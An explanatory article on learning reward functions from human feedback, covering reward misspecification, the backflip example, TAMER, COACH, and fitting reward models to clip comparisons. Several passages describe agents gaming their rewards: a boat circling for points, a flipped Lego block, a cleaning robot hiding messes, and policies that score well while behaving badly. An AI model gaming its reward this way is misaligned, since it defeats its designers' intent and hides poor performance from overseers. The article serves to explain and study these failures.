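# Learning reward functions from periodic human feedback

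## Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

Learning a reward function from human feedback is a way to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. At intervals during training, people look at short samples of the system's behaviour and judge them. A program fits a scoring rule to those judgements, and the system learns to score highly under that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, used the method to train systems that controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. Developers have since applied it to language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

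### Agents, policies and rewards

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's introductory course *Key Concepts in RL* sets out the vocabulary. The program is the *agent*, and the world it acts in is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and sends back an *action*, such as a joystick move or a set of motor torques. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A *trajectory* is a sequence of observations and actions.

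A *reward function* attaches a number to each step. If r_t is the reward at step t, the total over a trajectory of T steps is

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

and training changes the policy so as to make the expected total as large as possible. (Many systems also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones.) The designer's intentions enter only through these numbers. If a policy collects a high total in a way the designer never imagined, the training algorithm treats it as a good policy.

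### How a written reward goes wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of winning the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

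In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute this to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Some shaping is harmless. If a designer rewards every gain in progress and subtracts the same amount for every loss, a boat that returns to its starting point earns roughly nothing. CoastRunners never subtracts points, so a boat can keep raising its score by circling.

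Rewarding only the outcome can also go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the red block to line up with the blue one. A designer can add these requirements, but has to think of them first, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss.

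For many ordinary tasks, it is unclear how to even begin writing a reward function. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function of camera pixels corresponds to a clean table. A rough substitute can reward the wrong behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no messes. The robot might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. Unlike the boat and the Lego block, this example is hypothetical.

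In practice people write rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who train driving agents. They described their process for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent behaved acceptably. Language models now do much of this drafting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how a model writes candidate reward functions as code, a program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. The resulting policies can still score well while behaving badly. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Some flailed when they should have walked. The fault lay at least partly in the benchmark, since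 two scripted policies, one hopping while facing backwards and the other rocking in place, scored about as well. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper, but it is easy to see that a humanoid rocking in place is not walking.

### The backflip

The best-known example of learning a reward function from human feedback is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips. Gymnasium's documentation page *Hopper* describes the robot as a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. An action consists of three torques, one for each joint, and an observation consists of eleven numbers giving the positions and speeds of the body parts.

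OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward function that the researchers wrote by hand to get this figure to flip:

reward = backroll × (1.0 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

- **backroll** is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards.
- **height** is the height of the torso, so the same rotation earns more in the air than near the ground.
- **vel_act** is each joint's torque multiplied by the speed at which that joint is turning, added over the three joints. It pays for motors that drive the joints hard in the direction they are already moving.
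- **backslide** is the speed at which the body travels backwards.

Because backroll multiplies everything else, height and effort add nothing to the reward without rotation. If the torso is 1.25 metres up and rotates backwards at 5 radians per second, with idle joints and no sideways travel, the reward for that step is 5 × (1 + 0.375), or about 6.9. A robot standing still gets zero, and one rotating forwards at the same height and speed gets about minus 6.9. Over a whole run, the sum of the leading term measures how far the torso has turned backwards. No term directly rewards landing on the foot, so a good landing raises the total only because a fallen robot cannot easily keep turning.

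Writing a reward function for a backflip by hand took two hours. It worked, although OpenAI calls the resulting backflip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human feedback. For that version, a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the clip closer to a backflip. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time, while the agent built up about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

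The contrast between two hours and one is weak evidence, because it concerns one task and one attempt at a formula, and the people who built the method both gave the feedback and judged the elegance. Christiano and colleagues also write that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for behaviours like this one, which is too strong a claim for the backflip, since OpenAI published a formula that works. The example does show that the two approaches require different skills, since writing the formula required knowing what all those numbers measure and how to weigh them against each other, while giving feedback required knowing what a backflip looks like.

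### Writing, demonstrating and judging

Writing a reward function works well for conveying a goal when a program can measure success, such as a win at chess. When a program can't measure success, a person may still be able to show the agent what to do.

In imitation learning, the agent copies what the demonstrator did in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain the demonstration, and the agent then trains on that function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as a suitable task, because an expert can demonstrate it even though it may be difficult to write down exactly how a driver should weigh one consideration against another. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good.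 Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore suggest choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

Demonstration requires somebody who can perform the task, and nobody can make a single mechanical leg hop by setting three torques many times a second. Christiano and colleagues have such cases in mind when they mention robots with many moving parts and bodies quite unlike a human's.

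The remaining option is to have the person judge the agent's own attempts, which requires less of them than either alternative. But OpenAI acknowledges that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. Some tasks also go wrong in ways that no viewer can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated closely with benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36). One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, which is enough to cause severe pain but hard to see on video.

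### Why a person cannot supply every reward

Even when people can judge behaviour, they can't practically serve as the reward function by entering a number at every step, because training takes too many steps.

In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the robot, or 10 to 40 steps per second. At that rate, seventy hours of experience contains roughly 2.5 to 10 million steps. The contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison, and judging single steps would have been hardly any faster than judging short clips. Judging every step for one robot doing one trick would therefore have taken 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work, with 2.5 million steps at 3 seconds each. With 10 million steps at 5 seconds each, it would have taken 14,000 hours, or about seven years.

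By contrast, 900 comparisons of two such clips amount to 45 minutes of footage, about 1 percent of the 70 hours. Across the experiments, Christiano and colleagues put the share of behaviour that received feedback below 1 percent. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share a person has to review at around 0.1 percent.

Some earlier systems learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues consider this infeasible for Atari games, where a good policy takes thousands of hours of play to learn. They instead used a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. It is fitted so that its numbers agree with the human judgements collected so far. Once fitted, it can supply a reward at every step, including the great majority that no person watched, using little computation. For those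 steps the reward is an estimate, and the agent trains on it as if it were the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reward model cuts human interaction by about three orders of magnitude. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of labour, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons much further.

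They set four requirements for a method of this kind:

1. It should handle tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour without necessarily being able to demonstrate it.
2. People who are not experts should be able to teach the agent.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should be economical with the person's feedback.

Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. They claim an advance on the third requirement. The earlier work dealt with small problems, including continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and relied on hand-coded features. The 2017 experiments covered robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-coded features.

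### Scalable oversight

A year earlier, Amodei and colleagues had named the underlying problem "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists it among five ways a machine learning system might cause accidents. It arises when a designer can evaluate the true objective but cannot practically do so often. For the office robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody will do that for every training run, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but these miss things. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it can only occasionally check by asking people what they have lost.

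Amodei and colleagues propose to study this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent receives its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but the researchers score it on all of them. In the version they find most interesting, the agent can ask for the reward where knowing it would help most. They first suggest training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions where the real reward is missing, with some allowance for uncertainty. They also suggest trying this on Atari games. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, and the 2017 method follows this plan closely but makes an important change by having the person compare two clips instead of stating a reward.

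The term "scalable oversight" has since widened. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, still lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one of the practical challenges behind scalable oversight. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines scalable oversight as the search for ways to supervise models that are more capable or knowledgeable than their supervisors. The backflip is a problem of the older kind, because any judge can tell a good one from a bad one and only the judge's time is scarce.

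## What a human judgement tells the agent

A person who watches an agent doesn't have to compare clips. They can also approve or disapprove as the agent goes along, much as people train dogs. Suppose somebody is teaching a virtual dog to walk to a house, and presses a key marked "good" after one of its steps. A learning program has to turn the key press into a change of behaviour, and "good" could mean several things:

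- The press is a reward, like points in a game, and the dog should collect as many as it can.
- The press is a verdict on the step, which was the right thing to do in that place.
- The press is a verdict relative to the dog's current behaviour. The step was better than what the dog usually does there, but may not be the best.
- The press ranks this attempt above another one, and leaves open whether either was any good.

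*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) points out that treating feedback as a reward or as a verdict leads to the same behaviour when the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press. The behaviour differs when a task takes several steps.

### Praise as a reward to collect

If the house is three steps away and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step away, a dog that walks straight there gets 3 and the episode ends. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back gets +1 every two steps, so it has 4 after eight steps and 50 after a hundred. Even with a bonus of 20 for arriving, pacing gets more reward after about fifty steps. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore never go into the house, although the trainer rewarded only correct steps.

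A *positive reward cycle* is a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. The CoastRunners boat found one in the game's scoring. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe another in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in tiny circles near the start because the reward function did not penalise riding away from the goal.

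The dog's trainer can close the loophole by charging 1 for every step away. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, includes a proof that this is the only kind of repair. Let F(x, y) be the payment for moving from progress level x to level y. The payments around every loop add up to zero if and only if

F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some function h. If the payments have this form, they cancel around any loop. For the converse, define h(x) as F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back must sum to zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 then gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which is the formula above. Paying the agent its current level of progress at every step fails the test, because the agent can stand still at a high level and keep collecting.

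A related theorem guarantees that adding the discounted difference of a fixed function h to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But human feedback changes, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists shifting feedback among the conditions in current systems that the classical guarantee did not need to cover.

To avoid positive cycles, a trainer would have to ensure that no loop the agent might find gives a net reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people do this. Their 39 participants saw a three-by-three grid with a house in the top right corner, a path up the left side and along the top, and a garden on the other four tiles. They watched 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock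 (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses along a six-step loop that went up the path, one tile along the top, down through the garden and back to the start. Rewards for the correct steps outweighed punishments for walking on the garden, so the loop earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a net gain.

Of the 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they didn't simply misjudge what dogs like. The wording of the scale didn't matter much either. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with one scale that offered only physical rewards and punishments and another that offered only praise and scolding, and found positive cycles in 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 participants. In the original experiment, 16 people rewarded any step onto the path, even one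 that led away from the house, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing back and forth.

Trainers do cut back on rewards as the learner improves. When 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days, the loop still earned an average of +0.67 on the last day, and 24 of them gave it a net gain. In a longer version, the average had dropped to +0.19 after seven days of perfect behaviour, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These dogs followed a script, so no trainer saw one exploit the loop. In a further set of experiments, participants taught programs that did learn from them. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as communication.

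How much harm this does depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The agent considers only the next reward when γ = 0 and counts distant rewards in full when γ = 1. In the second case, a loop with a net gain has infinite value if the agent can repeat it forever.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured the effect in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to climb out. They trained new agents on 19 reward models, each fitted to one person's feedback, at different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit under any of the models. At γ = 0.99, it never reached the top under 18 of them. Yet under every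 model the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

Those trainers had taught agents that used γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents in a maze, with the discount factor already set during training. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 fitted models contained at least one loop with a net gain. One cause is that people tend to give more reward than punishment. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so in total, including eight whose agents could hardly play the game they were learning.

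Another cause is that reaching the goal ends both the episode and the praise, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid the goal. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone removed this incentive by letting simple tasks continue after the agent reached the goal. This reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, but the problem returned when the learning algorithm updated its estimates mostly for situations close to the agent's current one, as it might have to in a larger task.

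### TAMER: praise as a verdict on the action

If praise is a judgement of the action, the trainer has already considered where the action leads. The agent then has no reason to add up praise over time and only has to predict which action the trainer would approve of and take it. Knox and Stone built a method on this idea in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, 2008) and extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

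While the agent acts, a person watches and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program first has to decide which action the press refers to, because people take time to react. In Tetris this is easy, since the agent places less than one piece per second. In Mountain Car it acts about every 150 milliseconds, so the program spreads each press over several recent actions. It assumes that the delay lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, the shares work out as follows:

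| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The next step is regression, which means fitting a function to examples. The program describes each situation and action by a list of numbers, or features, and averages the features of the recent actions according to their shares of the credit. Call the result f. The model predicts the trainer's feedback as a weighted sum, w · f. If the trainer actually gave feedback h, the program adjusts the weights by

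w ← w + α × (h − w · f) × f

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. A prediction that was too low therefore rises, and one that was too high falls. When the trainer presses nothing, the program makes no update, because silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention.

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. It needs no separate mechanism for trying new actions because, if that action is bad, the trainer keeps punishing it until its predicted feedback falls below that of another action.

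Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, four of them without any background in computer science. By the third game, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines a game. The fastest autonomous learner that Knox and Stone list for comparison was clearing about 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But slower methods ended up far ahead. A genetic algorithm that had learned nothing by game 500 was clearing 586,103 lines by game 3,000. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Each trainer had also already practised on two other agents, which the count of three games leaves out.

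TAMER used hand-picked features, such as the heights of the Tetris columns. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that took screen images as input. With 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

### COACH: praise relative to current behaviour

TAMER's regression works best if a trainer gives the same action the same feedback throughout training. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a fitting method that could adapt to changing feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this expectation directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

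Researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route. The researchers then compared the feedback, on a scale from −50 to 50, that the three groups gave for the first step of that round.

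| What the dog had done before | Mean feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green tiles | 9.8 |
| Alright: avoided the green tiles but took a detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest route around the green tiles | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's past behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from both the "alright" and "good" groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

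MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore the expected gain or loss from taking action a in s instead of following the policy.

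Take a situation with three possible actions, whose Q values are 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes one of them, V is about equal to that action's value, and the advantages are as follows:

| The agent's usual action | Advantage of the action worth 1 | Advantage of the action worth 2 | Advantage of the action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| worth 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| worth 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
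| worth 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage function praises a mediocre action while the agent usually does worse, gives no feedback once the agent has adopted it, and punishes it after the agent has learned something better. Animal trainers similarly reward rough approximations of a trick early on.

The advantage formula only partly matches the experiment. The "alright" dogs repeated their usual step, which has an advantage of zero, yet they received the most negative feedback on average. The participants may have been punishing the dog's failure to improve, or comparing its step with the route they wanted. The experiment gives good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but not that people follow this formula.

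MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for such feedback, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no reward model. It makes recent actions more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

They also tried COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and shuttling between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the simpler ones but failed at those the trainer built up from parts. One test shows why. The trainer first taught a TAMER robot to stay put when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When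 the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single small reward as the new value of staying, and lowered its estimate until it fell below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. The robot results are demonstrations, not measurements, and come from a single trainer who co-wrote the paper.

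COACH learns only while somebody is giving feedback, which makes it impractical for long training runs such as those on Atari games. A reward model avoids this, but has to combine judgements from different stages of training. If the trainer rewarded a step early on and punished the same step later, a model fitted to both scores will predict a value in between that the trainer never meant.

### Comparing two attempts

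One way to handle shifting standards is to show the judge two attempts together and ask which is better. The judge may expect more from the agent in the tenth hour than in the first, but will hold both attempts in a pair to the same standard.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a program that showed an expert two short runs that began in the same situation. The method relies on the assumption that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers the run closer to it. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of that policy and searched for the pair of runs that would be most informative to show next. Across four test problems, choosing pairs this way could take far fewer questions than choosing them at random. The answers came from a simulated expert that followed the assumption, so the experiments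 show that the method works if the assumption holds, but they don't test whether people judge this way.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag started from swarm robotics, where an expert can't write down a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often tell which of two results is better. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the agent demonstrates a new policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the agent uses the rankings to estimate how good other policies would be and to choose the next one to demonstrate. *APRIL* (2012) added a way to choose informative demonstrations, and learned competent policies for Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment from a couple of dozen rankings. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), written with Souplet, the agent estimates the user's competence as well as their preferences, because users sometimes rank wrongly.

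A judge who compares two clips doesn't have to invent a rating scale. Two people who would rate the same clip 4 and 7 may well agree that it is better than another clip. Comparisons can also expose a positive cycle, because a judge who sees one dog pacing and another going into the house will choose the second. A loop that lasts longer than a clip could still go unnoticed, since each part may look like progress.

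A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, whereas a rating on a five-point scale can convey more than two. The choice doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is, or whether either clip is good. It also doesn't show which moment decided the judgement, while a key press at least points to the last second or so. That moment is even harder to identify when the judge compares whole trajectories, as in the work of Akrour and his co-authors in 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

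Comparisons between clips of equal length also do not fix the zero point of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so every comparison comes out the same. But in a task that can end, the zero point determines whether the agent hurries to finish or puts it off, so the designer has to set it some other way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons or scores work better in practice.

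### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put all these signals into one framework. Whatever the person does, they choose one option from a set, and each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. They tend to choose options whose behaviour earns a high reward under the reward function they have in mind:

P(c) is proportional to exp(β × r(c))

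Here r(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random. A program can use the formula to infer the reward function from the person's choice, by assigning higher probability to reward functions that would have made that choice likely. The set of options and what they stand for differ from signal to signal.

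| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | either clip | what the robot does in that clip |
| Demonstrates a task | every trajectory the person could have performed | that trajectory |
| Praises or punishes | praise or punishment | praise: what the robot just did; punishment: what the person expected it to do |
| Can switch the robot off | off or on | off: the robot stays where it is; on: the robot carries on |

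Under this scheme, praise depends on the person's expectations, so a trainer who expects little will praise a mediocre step. Because every signal is evidence about the same reward function, a program can combine a demonstration with a few comparisons and an occasional press of the off switch. The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. If they could have corrected the robot gently but switched it off instead, they probably thought that letting it continue would be harmful.

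The program has to infer the options correctly, which is hard for praise and punishment because the trainer only imagines one of them. Participants with an "alright" dog had already seen it take the detour twice, and still punished it for doing so again. If a program took the other option to be the detour they had come to expect, it would infer that the detour was worse than itself. With a comparison, both options are on the screen, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used to fit their reward model.

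## Turning comparisons into a reward function

A judge's answer concerns a whole clip, but the agent needs a number at every step. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method of ranking items from paired comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues applied it to clips:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2))

- **P(1 ≻ 2)** is the probability that the judge prefers the first clip to the second.
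- **R_1** is the first clip's total reward, which is the sum of the reward model's outputs for the steps in the clip.
- **R_2** is the same sum for the second clip.
- **exp(x)** is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R_1) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R_2 − R_1)), so only the difference between the totals matters. The probability is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.731 when the first is larger by 1, and 0.953 when it is larger by 3. The formula omits the reliability parameter β because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every reward, so its value can't be separated from the scale of the rewards using comparisons alone.

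Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 points. Unlike a chess rating, which is unreliable until the player has played some games, a clip's total reward can be computed by the reward model even if nobody has judged the clip.

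### The loss for one answer

To fit the reward model, a program adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the answers the judge actually gave. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −[μ_1 × ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ_2 × ln P(2 ≻ 1)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and μ_1 and μ_2 record the judge's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the judge preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if the second, and both 0.5 for a tie. If the judge answers "can't tell", the program discards the pair. Contractors had instructions to choose "tie" when the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they didn't understand what was happening. In a task about balancing a pendulum, two fallen pendulums were a tie, while a pendulum off the side of the screen was often a "can't tell".

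Suppose the reward model gives two clips totals of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 0.731. The table shows the loss for each answer and how strongly that answer pushes each total up or down during training.

| Judge's answer | Loss | Push on the first total (1.2) | Push on the second total (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
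| Second clip is better | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 |

The push on the first total is μ_1 minus the predicted probability, so an answer the model rated likely changes the totals little and one it rated unlikely changes them a lot. If training moved each total by a tenth of its push, a preference for the first would widen the gap from 1 to 1.054, a preference for the second would narrow it to 0.854, and a tie would narrow it to 0.954.

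A tie has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when the reward model's totals for the two clips are equal. The lowest average loss a reward model can reach therefore rises with the share of ties in the data. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, mostly used synthetic labels, which a program generates by comparing the clips' game scores. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, many pairs were ties and the minimum loss was high. In the racing game Enduro, the loss stayed at more than four times its minimum, yet the agent learned to play well. Points in Enduro depend on speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The reward model did not capture many of these small differences, but it did capture important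 events such as crashes.

Splitting a tie half and half is a workaround, since the Bradley-Terry model has no probability for a tie. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) mentions two extensions that include one, the Rao-Kupper model (1967) and the Davidson model (1970).

### Allowing for slips

According to the formula, a judge almost never gets an obvious case wrong. At a difference of 10, the wrong answer should come up about once in 22,000 comparisons. But people misread clips and press wrong keys at some rate however obvious the case is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

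P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

In the example above, this assumption lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the assumption amounts to a 5 percent error rate in obvious cases. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent among human judges.

The correction matters most when the reward model gives two clips very different totals. If the totals differ by 10 and the judge picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 10 without the correction and about 3 with it. The gradient on each total shrinks even more, from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect on training. Without the correction, judges' mistakes also limit the difference the model can learn. If judges pick the better clip 95 percent of the time in every obvious case, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, whether that clip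 is somewhat better or vastly better. With the correction, any large difference is compatible with 95 percent agreement.

The same arithmetic also discounts a judge's correct answer when the reward model is badly wrong, because the program can't distinguish that answer from a mistake. Training therefore corrects the model's most confident errors slowly, which is one reason to keep its predictions from becoming extreme.

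### From clips to steps

Each human judgement compares whole clips, without marking which moment decided it. Training can often identify that moment because the same network scores every step of every clip, and a clip's total is the sum of its step scores.

Take two clips of 25 steps from BeamRider, a game about shooting enemy ships. In the first clip, the agent hits a ship in one step and nothing happens in the other 24. In the second, nothing happens at all. If a hit is worth s and an uneventful step is worth u, the totals are

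R_1 = s + 24u and R_2 = 25u

and the difference is s − u. When the judge prefers the first clip, training pushes up the reward of each of its steps and pushes down the reward of each step in the second clip, all by the same amount. Uneventful steps receive 24 pushes up and 25 down, which nearly cancel, while the hit receives one push up and none down.

A single comparison may not show which feature of a clip led the person to prefer it. If the agent's ship hits something in the preferred clip and nothing in the other, the hit could explain the preference. But if the ship is also on the left of the screen in the preferred clip and on the right in the other, its position would explain the preference equally well. Separating the two explanations takes other comparisons, such as one with a clip in which the ship is on the left but hits nothing. If two features always occur together, no number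 of comparisons will separate them, and the model may assign reward to either.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) makes this division of credit visible. The method replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that sorts steps into about 20 kinds. It first uses the comparisons to estimate a total for each trajectory, then spreads each total evenly over the trajectory's steps, and finally gives each kind of step the average of its shares. Suppose two ten-step trajectories have totals of 10 and 0, so each step gets a share of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A kind of step that occurs eight times in the first trajectory and twice in the second gets a reward of 0.8, and a kind with the opposite counts gets 0.2. Adding up these rewards gives the trajectories new totals of 6.8 and 3.2, which preserves their order but shrinks the difference.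 On simulated aircraft-handling tasks, the trees were broadly competitive with neural networks.

The total covers only the steps in the clip, so judges have to ignore everything else. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to decide only on events they saw, and to disregard whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level.

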